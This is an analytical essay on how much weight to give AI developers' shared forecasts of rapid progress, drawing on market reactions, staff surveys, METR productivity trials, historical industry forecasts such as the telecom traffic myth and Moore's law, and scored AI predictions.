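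Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the title's question with "No" when the first version appeared. The 2026 version instead concludes that investors "do take seriously the possibility of transformative AI", because releases move the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI. It also lists ways yields could fall while investors expect faster growth. For example, the gains might go mainly to rich people who save a lot, or higher tax revenue might make government debt safer. The asset manager PIMCO similarly argues that AI may lower interest rates for some years even if it raises long-run growth.

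Daniel Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also studied open models, whose weights anyone can download. Across 47 models, yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the combined change was roughly zero. He found no meaningful difference by model quality or by whether Metaculus forecasts moved closer. That suggests investors may have been reacting more to who would profit from AI, or to unrelated events around the same dates, than to the pace of progress.

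Bond yields may add little independent evidence, even though most bond traders have no AI model to promote. If a belief in very fast progress can push yields either up or down, a movement in either direction has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Traders also react to releases that come from the developers, so even a clear reaction would mainly show how informed outsiders interpret the developers' evidence.

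### Programmers who felt faster

Practitioners have more direct evidence, because they find out every day whether an AI system helps them. METR tested how reliable their impressions are in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

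Before they started, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer than they would have without it. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, having predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The sample was small, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, the programmers were wrong, on average, to think the tools had sped them up. They had used the tools themselves on code they knew extremely well, and averaging their opinions would not have removed the error. Perhaps supervising an AI system feels easier than writing code, so time seems to pass more quickly. If so, thousands of programmers could share the same illusion without discussing it.

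The result is now out of date as a measurement of AI. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning programmers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The newcomers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

METR considered even these figures unreliable, because programmers had become so attached to AI that many wouldn't work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks in case METR told them to do the work without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city when used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Holding back tasks could greatly reduce the measured time saving. If AI saves 10% of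 the time on half of all tasks and 70% on the other half, the average saving is 40%. If programmers withhold four-fifths of the second kind, the trial will measure a saving of only 20%.

METR therefore concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but that the trial gave little indication of how much more. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that by October, AI was responsible for most of a large acceleration in the company's progress. The 2025 slowdown was therefore not a lasting effect of AI.

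The first trial also doesn't discredit everything practitioners report. The programmers misjudged how much time AI saved them, which is hard to estimate without a comparison. Practitioners can much more easily see whether this year's model can finish a job that last year's couldn't. Comparing one model with the next also removes any bias that affects both judgments equally. For the capability trend, these comparisons deserve more weight than productivity claims, such as the 50% boost employees reported in an earlier Anthropic survey.

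The Decoder describes another Anthropic survey, however, in which Claude users' expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent" whatever their experience. Progress may be so obvious that beginners notice it as readily as experts. But many users may instead have taken their forecasts from the same public discussion, in which case it would be a mistake to count each user's forecast as separate evidence.

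### What Anthropic's employees expect

The developers' employees have first-hand experience and access to unreleased models. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compared the views of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. Everyone in the surveys answered individually, unlike the employees who signed a common statement in July.

| | Anthropic staff | US public |
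|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% of adults |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their own job by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of adults who use AI at work |

According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees took part in August. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers left them out. Counting them would reduce the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When the polling company repeated the public survey in September, the 39% had risen to 44%.

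None of this comes close to closing the gap with 91%. Yet the employees and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. If the employees were simply prone to exaggerate, they would probably have overrated present systems as well. The two groups disagree about how quickly AI will improve from here. Private evidence could help the employees answer that question, but it is also where a shared bias would be hardest to detect.

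The researchers thought the groups differed mainly in their experience with AI, and Anthropic's staff have a lot of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. The same employees also produced more after they adopted new AI tools. The company recorded this output, so it is better evidence than people's sense that they are working faster, although more code isn't necessarily more progress.

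Self-selection could produce the same survey result even if employees had no special knowledge. Suppose half the people qualified to work at Anthropic expect a Nobel-level AI discovery by 2030, and they are ten times as likely as the others to join the company. Then ten of every eleven new employees, or 91%, will already expect one when they start. The real difference may be much smaller, but a company famous for predicting powerful AI is unlikely to attract believers and sceptics equally.

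Employees' views may also become more alike after they join. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) repeats a Washington Post account of how Amodei leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Money is another shared influence, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, writes of "IPO hopefuls" alongside the true believers. By the formula for overlapping errors, a correlation of only 0.1 between employees' errors would make 1,334 of them worth about ten independent sources. If they mostly took their forecasts from Amodei, someone who had already read his essays would learn very little from the survey.

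Anthropic could separate selection from experience, which a single survey can't do, by asking recruits the same questions before they start and again a year later. If their forecasts shortened more than those of similar people who worked elsewhere, something they saw or heard inside the company must have changed their minds.

Comparisons between industry and academic experts partly test whether working in industry makes people optimistic about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls a panel of AI specialists, reported in 2025 that it saw no systematic differences between its computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts. Working in industry therefore doesn't seem to have that effect by itself. But the panel's industry group was much broader than the staff of the leading developers, whose jobs, shares and daily conversations are far more closely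 tied to AI improving quickly.

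## What happened when rivals in other industries agreed?

It is too early to check most of the forecasts that AI developers agree on, but we can check forecasts from some older industries. Rival telecom companies agreed that something in their industry would grow or arrive quickly, as did rival carmakers and rival cultured meat producers, and they were mostly wrong. Chipmakers agreed on a forecast that sounded just as bold, and they were right for decades.

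### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, much of the telecom industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The claim came from a single company, UUNet, which was the first to make it, according to Dreazen's (2002) *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. UUNet, a subsidiary of WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links that join smaller networks. In 1997, a paper by the software company Inktomi attributed the figure to UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* presented it as UUNet's estimate on one page and as fact on another, where only a note gave the source.

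The claim soon seemed to have many sources. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that the head of the carrier Level 3 told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and offered this as proof that the supply of fibre could not keep up. AT&T's internet business was telling its customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that market analysts compiled their figures from what carriers and equipment makers told them, and that carriers rushed to build networks when the analysts repeated the claim. A government department, two rival carriers and an analyst could all have been repeating a single source.

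Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, checked the claim with his colleague K. G. Coffman. They had precise data up to 1994, when the US government still funded the main backbone, and estimated traffic after that. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) found that traffic doubled about once a year from 1990 to 1994, then grew about ninetyfold over 1995 and 1996, as web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought in the general public. UUNet's figure was therefore roughly right for those two years, but by 1997 growth had fallen back to about one doubling a year. The last column below shows what would have happened if traffic had kept doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996.

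| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | With doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000 the claim was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. A careful observer could have noticed this without inside information. Odlyzko started from the backbone's known traffic at the end of 1994 and doubled it every three months for six years, which multiplies it by almost 17 million. Even with 500 million internet users worldwide, each would have had to use about 1.5 million bits per second day and night. Most people had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and they used them for less than an hour a day.

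Many of UUNet's competitors knew that the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers what they had believed, and reported the answers in *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Engineers at large carriers could see how much traffic UUNet exchanged with them and how much equipment its suppliers delivered, and by the late 1990s they were sure that its network could not be growing that fast. They said almost nothing in public. Some felt loyal to a small profession, and at least one had found the myth useful because expansion plans got little scrutiny when people thought the internet was growing explosively. Managers at Genuity, a smaller carrier, decided that speaking out would hurt the company because people might suspect it of losing market share.

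Genuity's reasoning suggests that rivalry can also discourage companies from correcting a common bias. If everyone believes that traffic is growing twelvefold and one carrier says that it is only doubling, people will naturally conclude that this carrier is doing badly. A developer that announced slower progress in AI could face the same suspicion.

The correction spread slowly even inside AT&T. Odlyzko's laboratory had published its estimate that internet traffic was doubling each year in 1998, but the managers of AT&T's internet business didn't hear of it until customers asked about the discrepancy at the end of 2000. Odlyzko persuaded them at a meeting that the estimate was right. It meant that AT&T was gaining market share, since its own traffic was growing fourfold a year, yet many of the managers seemed disappointed.

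The people who sincerely believed the claim were often practitioners. Engineers who had joined small internet providers in the late 1990s remembered struggling desperately to keep up with demand, and one described traffic that grew a thousandfold in two years. They were right about their own networks. But a small company that survives a boom has usually grown much faster than the market, so a hundred such engineers could all have overestimated how fast total traffic was growing.

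UUNet may not have set out to deceive anyone. WorldCom later said that the figure referred to its network's capacity, meaning how much data the links could carry, and not to traffic. Odlyzko found that its executives' claims were mostly about capacity. In another message to the same list, he described a questioner asking WorldCom's John Sidgmore about traffic and Sidgmore answering about capacity, apparently without either of them noticing. But in September 2000 UUNet's chief operating officer was still telling the Washington Post that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years. By the end of that year O'Dell himself was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold, according to Odlyzko's original query to the list.

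Carriers invested heavily because of the claim. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in 2001 that companies had laid 100 million miles of optical fibre around the world in two years, at a cost of $35 billion. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko calculated that the length of American long-distance fibre grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

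If internet traffic was doubling every year, it would grow sixteenfold in four years, but total long-distance traffic would grow only about fourfold, because the internet used just 10% of long-distance bandwidth in 1997. Private business lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. The carriers overestimated the internet's growth and then applied that rate to the whole network.

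Dreazen reports that by 2002 carriers were using only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States, bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of two years, and most of the long-haul data carriers had filed for bankruptcy protection. The 2.7% figure somewhat exaggerates the waste, because a company that has paid to dig a trench may sensibly lay spare fibre in it. A consultant's estimate is a better guide. It put spending from 1997 to 2002 at least $70 billion above what traffic growth justified, according to Mondaq's *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*, which repeats the estimate from the Boston Globe.

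### Driverless cars by about 2020

The carmakers' agreement was different because each company made a promise about its own product instead of repeating a figure supplied by someone else. The promises below come from VentureBeat's *Self-driving car timeline for 11 top automakers*, MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*, Business Insider and a list of missed deadlines on Techyes.

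| Company | Promise | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | cars that can drive themselves | 2017 |
| General Motors | mass production of cars without steering wheels | 2019 |
| Baidu | self-driving cars on sale in China | 2020 |
| Renault-Nissan | autonomous cars for city driving | 2020 |
| Ford | a commercial fleet without steering wheels or pedals | 2021 |
| BMW | an entirely autonomous car on the road | 2021 |
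| Lyft | most of its rides in fully driverless cars | 2021 |

The companies had spent money in line with their forecasts. To meet its date, Ford bought an Israeli machine-learning company, invested $75 million in a maker of laser sensors and planned to double its staff in Silicon Valley. Like Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, this spending suggests that Ford believed its forecast, even though the forecast was wrong.

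Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted in 2019 that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", as Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* reported. Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, said the promised car would work only in one area of a city and would not be for sale. Tesla missed its 2017 date and then another in early 2020. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, and Lyft announced the sale of its own the following April, according to Pushing Pixels. Most of Lyft's rides were supposed to be driverless by then.

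Quartz's *The past, present, and future of self-driving cars* reported a warning from Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, that no carmaker or technology company was even close to "Level 5" autonomy, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions. Yet Toyota was also among the companies that had announced self-driving cars by 2020, according to *It's 2020, Where Are All Of These Self Driving Cars* (Agent009, 2020). Both statements could be honest, because "self-driving" could mean anything from a car that stays in its lane on a motorway to one that needs no steering wheel. The similar dates made the companies seem to agree more than they did.

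Some promises also included intermediate steps that observers could have checked. Carlos Ghosn, then head of Renault-Nissan, expected cars to handle a single motorway lane, then several lanes, and then city streets, all before 2020. If the early steps had been late, observers would have had reason to doubt the city-streets deadline years in advance.

Driverless cars did arrive, mostly from one company. Waymo (2026), owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported that it gave 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas by February 2026. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* put the figure at 500,000 a week in ten markets. In September Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed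 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, but its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

The industry was therefore wrong about when driverless cars would arrive, and most of its companies were wrong about their own prospects. But anyone who concluded in 2021 that the technology would never work was also wrong. Missed dates are evidence that companies were overconfident about speed, but much weaker evidence that the technology is impossible.

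### Cultured meat, always a few years away

Several companies hope to sell cultured meat, which they grow from animal cells without slaughtering animals. Unusually, their forecasts have been collected and scored. Dullaghan, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, assembled 273 public predictions in *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021). Journalists at Mother Jones had already gathered 186 of them, mainly from companies and a handful of researchers.

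By January 2022, 90 predictions about cultured meat reaching the market could be checked. Ten had come true, and the other 80 (89%) had all been too optimistic. Dullaghan scored the ten successes generously. One in the original count was a company's statement that its product would not be on sale for at least two years, and another was Eat Just announcing a sale that same week.

That sale took place in December 2020 at a private members' club in Singapore, where Eat Just sold, at a loss, chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat. Dullaghan's colleagues asked volunteers in the city to buy some, but the volunteers were unable to.

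The misses are weaker evidence against these forecasters than they look, because they are closely linked. No company sold any cultured meat before December 2020, so every earlier deadline failed. The same people also appear repeatedly in the data. The scientist Mark Post, for instance, predicted in 2014 that a commercially viable product was achievable within seven years, and in 2017 that his own was at least three years from sale. Eighty misses might therefore amount to only a few independent ones, just as many agreeing forecasts might. Dullaghan also warned that the predictions were not a representative sample, that many were vague and that few included a probability.

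The futurist Anders Sandberg, whose comment a reader posted below the article, also suspected that predictions are biased because people who think a technology is impossible or very far off tend not to name a date. Suppose ten experts expect a product within five years and forty have no idea when it will come. If only the ten publish dates, readers will see perfect agreement although most of the experts are unsure. Public forecasts of AGI could look more unanimous than expert opinion for the same reason.

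Here the observer's best clue was the forecasters' past predictions. In 2006 one scientist thought processed cultured meat could be made within five years if it was funded, and in 2016 the founders of Memphis Meats expected products on the market within five years. Asterisk's *Is Cultivated Meat For Real?* describes how companies kept postponing their target dates until people in the field began to gossip that the technology might be vaporware. The industry recovered some credibility in 2022, when one company began building a large factory and the US Food and Drug Administration gave another its approval.

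Sceptics can also be wrong. Rethink Priorities published a pessimistic forecast for cultured meat in 2022. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* reports that two independent evaluators later argued that the forecast probably understated the technology's prospects. They attributed this partly to the small number of forecasters and a mistake with units.

### Why the chipmakers were right

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals and predicted that this would continue. The prediction became known as Moore's law. Circuit densities then doubled every 18 to 24 months for almost 40 years, according to MIT Technology Review's *Great expectations*. Doubling every 24 months for 40 years multiplies density by about a million.

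Chipmakers agreed on a prediction that came true, partly because they agreed on it. Their agreement should have been weak evidence by the standards of the earlier sections, because they all knew the prediction, repeated it to one another and profited when customers believed it.

A new generation of chips needs new machines to print the circuits, new chemicals, purer silicon and new testing equipment, and different companies make them. A supplier that is ready two years before the others earns nothing until they catch up, and one that is late loses its customers. Each supplier therefore needs to know when everyone else will be ready. From the early 1990s, American chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps of what the industry would need in each coming generation, and by when. These roadmaps became international by the end of the decade.

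A published roadmap can help bring about the progress it predicts. Suppose the next generation of chips needs new products from five suppliers. Each must spend $300 million now, and will earn $1 billion if all five are ready on time and nothing otherwise. A supplier that is sure of its own work, but thinks each of the other four is only 70% likely to be ready, puts the chance that all four will be ready at 24%. Its expected income is $240 million, so it doesn't invest. If the others reason the same way, the new chips never appear. Now suppose a roadmap raises each supplier's confidence in each of the others to 90%. The chance that all four will be ready rises to 66% and the expected income to $656 million, so every supplier invests, and the new chips arrive on time if the suppliers' engineering works.

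Sociologists of technology noticed this mechanism in the 1990s. In his thesis *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises are "converted into requirements". Once customers and rivals plan around a promised chip, a company that fails to make it falls behind. He and Arie Rip developed the idea in a chapter on expectations for a book edited by Disco and van der Meulen. A passage from that book describes how laboratories judged their results against Moore's law and worked harder when they were about to fall short. Companies used the law to decide whether to develop products that needed future chips, and governments paid subsidies to help their industries keep up. Moore came to a similar view, saying that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

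### What agreement can cause

Agreement can lead to spending, because companies and investors decide what to spend, but it can't determine how much capability the spending produces. That depends on physics, engineering and how difficult the problem turns out to be.

Telecom carriers' shared belief led them to build capacity, which doubled about every five months for four years, but it couldn't produce traffic. When the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in 1998, a press release described a rapid rise in usage, but Coffman and Odlyzko checked the statistics and found that traffic had grown by less than a third. Ford's belief likewise led it to buy sensors and hire engineers, but didn't produce a car that could drive itself by 2021.

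Even among chipmakers, agreement could not overcome a physical limit. They had expected processors' clock speeds to keep rising along with density, but in the mid-2000s heat stopped clock speeds at around 4 gigahertz. The same companies, with the same roadmaps and incentives, continued to increase density.

AI developers' forecasts also attract money, which buys chips and data centres. A prediction that developers will train models with far more computing power is therefore partly self-fulfilling. Suppose their agreement persuades investors to pay for ten times as much computing power. If the increase cuts a model's failure rate on some set of tasks from 20% to 10%, the investment will look wise. If the rate falls only to 18%, the investment may look like the spending that led to the fibre glut. The developers' agreement helps bring about the tenfold increase but doesn't affect how far the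 failure rate then falls.

Even if none of the developers had any private knowledge, a listener could still reasonably expect faster progress after hearing them agree, because more money will go into AI. AI is closer to chips than to fibre in this respect, since developers have found that extra computing power usually produces better models, while extra fibre doesn't create traffic. The question of whether customers will pay enough for those models to justify the cost is much more like the one the carriers got wrong.

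### What set the chipmakers apart

The chipmakers differed from the others most clearly in how easily people could find out if their claims were wrong. They were no more independent, and they had at least as much interest in being believed.

| Industry | What rivals agreed on | What outsiders could measure | Usual wait for a check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | traffic doubles every 100 days | little after 1994, since carriers kept their data private | months, but few people checked | right for 1995 and 1996, then badly wrong |
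| Driverless cars | dates around 2020 | no agreed measure of progress | up to five years | mostly missed |
| Cultured meat | on sale within a few years | whether anyone was selling it | several years | 80 of 90 missed |
| Chips | density doubles every 18 to 24 months | components on each new chip | about two years | right for decades |

Anyone with a microscope could count the components on a new chip, and a new generation of chips arrived about every two years. A company that had fallen behind couldn't hide it for long, and the industry could revise its roadmap while errors were still small. A carmaker with a five-year deadline wasn't tested in this way until the deadline had nearly passed.

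The telecoms case shows the risk of relying on a measured series after the measurements stop. The claim about internet traffic growth was fairly accurate for two extraordinary years, but people kept repeating it for four years after growth had slowed. CAIDA, an internet measurement research group, noted that the true figures took five years to emerge because providers wouldn't release them. Forecasts of the AI capability trend are less exposed to this problem because METR and others keep measuring new models. Predicted dates for AGI have no such measurements behind them and are more like the carmakers' promises.

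These four cases can't show how often agreeing rivals are right. Journalists write about bankruptcies, broken promises and a forecast that held for 40 years, but hardly anyone writes about rivals who agreed on a modest forecast that came true. Three failures out of four therefore don't imply a 75% failure rate. The cases don't yield a likelihood ratio either, since that would also require industries in which rivals disagreed. To estimate a base rate, a researcher would have to list forecasts from many industries, including those on dull subjects and those on which rivals disagreed, before checking how any of them turned out.

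## How accurate have the AI developers' predictions been?

According to Todd (2026), the leaders of AI companies have predicted AI progress better than most independent forecasters. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compared forecasts with the results of the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, were the least accurate. Both they and the general public expected much less progress than happened. AI experts did better but also expected too little. The company leaders were almost the only group that expected too much, though Todd thought only slightly. Events they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

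Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, gave most of his forecasts to a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years.

| Measure | What others expected | What Todd expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | mostly less than Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
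| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming problems | well below Todd on average | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | mostly 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $225 billion for frontier AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
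| Share of work tasks done with AI help | mostly 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% by the end of 2025 |

Todd gave two reasons why his forecasts underestimated AI progress. First, AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. Second, he had misread how benchmark scores grow. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and the same rate of growth would take a score of 10% to 20%. Someone who adds two percentage points each time will soon forecast far too low.

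Todd has a stake in his finding that the chief executives were nearly right. In March 2025 he published an essay arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing chief executives' hype. He does report his own failures, though, and anyone can check the benchmark scores. His verdict on the leaders depends more on judgement, because many of their predictions didn't define what would count as success.

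### The mathematics that almost nobody expected

The largest error Todd describes came from AI researchers. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, roughly 30 years away. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

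Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected the result. He predicted it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Forecasters had already made a similar mistake about an easier goal. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites a 2022 study in which experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

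The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict what share of its members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of what had happened. In that scenario, which represents the AI leaders' vision, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. The panel's forecast was 23%, and Gizmodo mainly reported this as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But a panellist who expected an ambiguous outcome to split the panel 23 to 77 would also have answered 23%, so the figure doesn't measure how likely rapid progress is. The institute revised its report after critics explained the error.

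The panel still expects general ability to take decades. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it happens this century, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

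The panel underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to suspect that these dates are also too late, though it doesn't show by how much. An AI system could solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath and still be worse than good lawyers, managers or teachers at parts of their jobs. The panel could therefore have badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics and programming and still be roughly right about the last few occupations.

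### Outsiders who expected fast progress

Some people outside the companies predicted the trend quite well, for example in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and measured the actual pace of progress against the predicted pace. For example, AI 2027 had a leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to rise that much, so on this measure progress was about a third as fast as predicted.

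Across all the measures, progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary revision in July 2026 raised that estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%. An event that the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%.

These percentages look more exact than they are. The February figure was an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The grade for METR's time horizons also depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the central forecast of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

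The scenario overestimated progress on a coding benchmark and underestimated revenue. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model at that time scored 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company's annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, would be $18 billion by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Todd reports that by September 2026 the scenario's figure for the largest company was $38 billion, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

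A larger group also predicted benchmark results well. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast these results for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they shared much of the developers' outlook. Most of those with experience in AI had worked in the field for five years or less.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey began, with o3 included | Median forecast | Result |
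|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (skilled human = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contest problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
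| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Their revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. But even if they had started from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, and expected revenue to triple, they would have forecast only $19 billion. Actual revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. They also overestimated how worried the public would become.

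The FrontierMath forecast stands out because it was almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Todd's panel made its forecasts months later, yet most panellists expected a score below 32% by the end of 2026, though the two surveys may not have scored the benchmark in exactly the same way. Forecasters could therefore have made the accurate forecast without secret information from a developer, simply by expecting fast progress to continue.

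Epoch AI found no significant difference in the accuracy of benchmark forecasts between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later. Two people can agree that AI will soon pass a hard programming test and still disagree by decades about when it will reach human level. If the leaders of AI companies are good at predicting next year's scores, that is only weak evidence for their predictions of when human-level AI will arrive.

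### Ninety per cent of the code

One of the best-known predictions by a developer's leader is hard to score. In March 2025, Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world in which AI is "writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code".

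His first deadline therefore ran from June to September 2025. The figures below come from five sources. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research spoke to Anthropic employees for its investigation, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The technology news site The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction from industry surveys, and Claude gave it an F. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's own figures. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) summarises a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The fifth source is Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI building AI.

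| When | Months after the prediction | Whose code | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before late February 2025 | — | Anthropic's, merged into its codebase | low single digits | Anthropic |
| September 2025 | 6 | the whole industry's | about 40%, but 20% to 25% of code in use | The Information |
| October 2025 | 7 | Anthropic's, merged | about 50%, and about 90% on some teams | Redwood Research |
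| April 2026 | 13 | Google's new code | 75% | EconoTimes |
| May 2026 | 14 | Anthropic's, merged | more than 80% | Anthropic |
| 2026 survey, reported in October | up to 19 | new code across the industry | 47% | Cross |

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, the prediction was badly wrong, and 19 months later it still hadn't come true. Surveys of programmers give different figures for the share of code AI writes, partly because they measure different things. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* puts it at 65% of the code programmers commit, which is far below 90% even though Sonar sells tools for checking code and has a reason to emphasise how much AI writes.

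If Amodei meant Anthropic's code, how accurate his timing was depends on what counts as code. Engineers write many small scripts that they run once and throw away. Redwood Research thought that, with all such useful code included, the share written by AI in October 2025 was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, which would make Amodei nearly on time. He was late if only the code that Anthropic merged counts. Redwood Research guessed that a reasonable version of the prediction would take nine to 15 months to come true, which fits Todd's rule that "six months" means six to 18 months.

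By May 2026, Anthropic's leaders said that Claude wrote 90% or more of the company's code, while the official figure was above 80%. Anthropic explained that the leaders' figure included scripts and experiments. It also said the official figure was conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from other automated tools.

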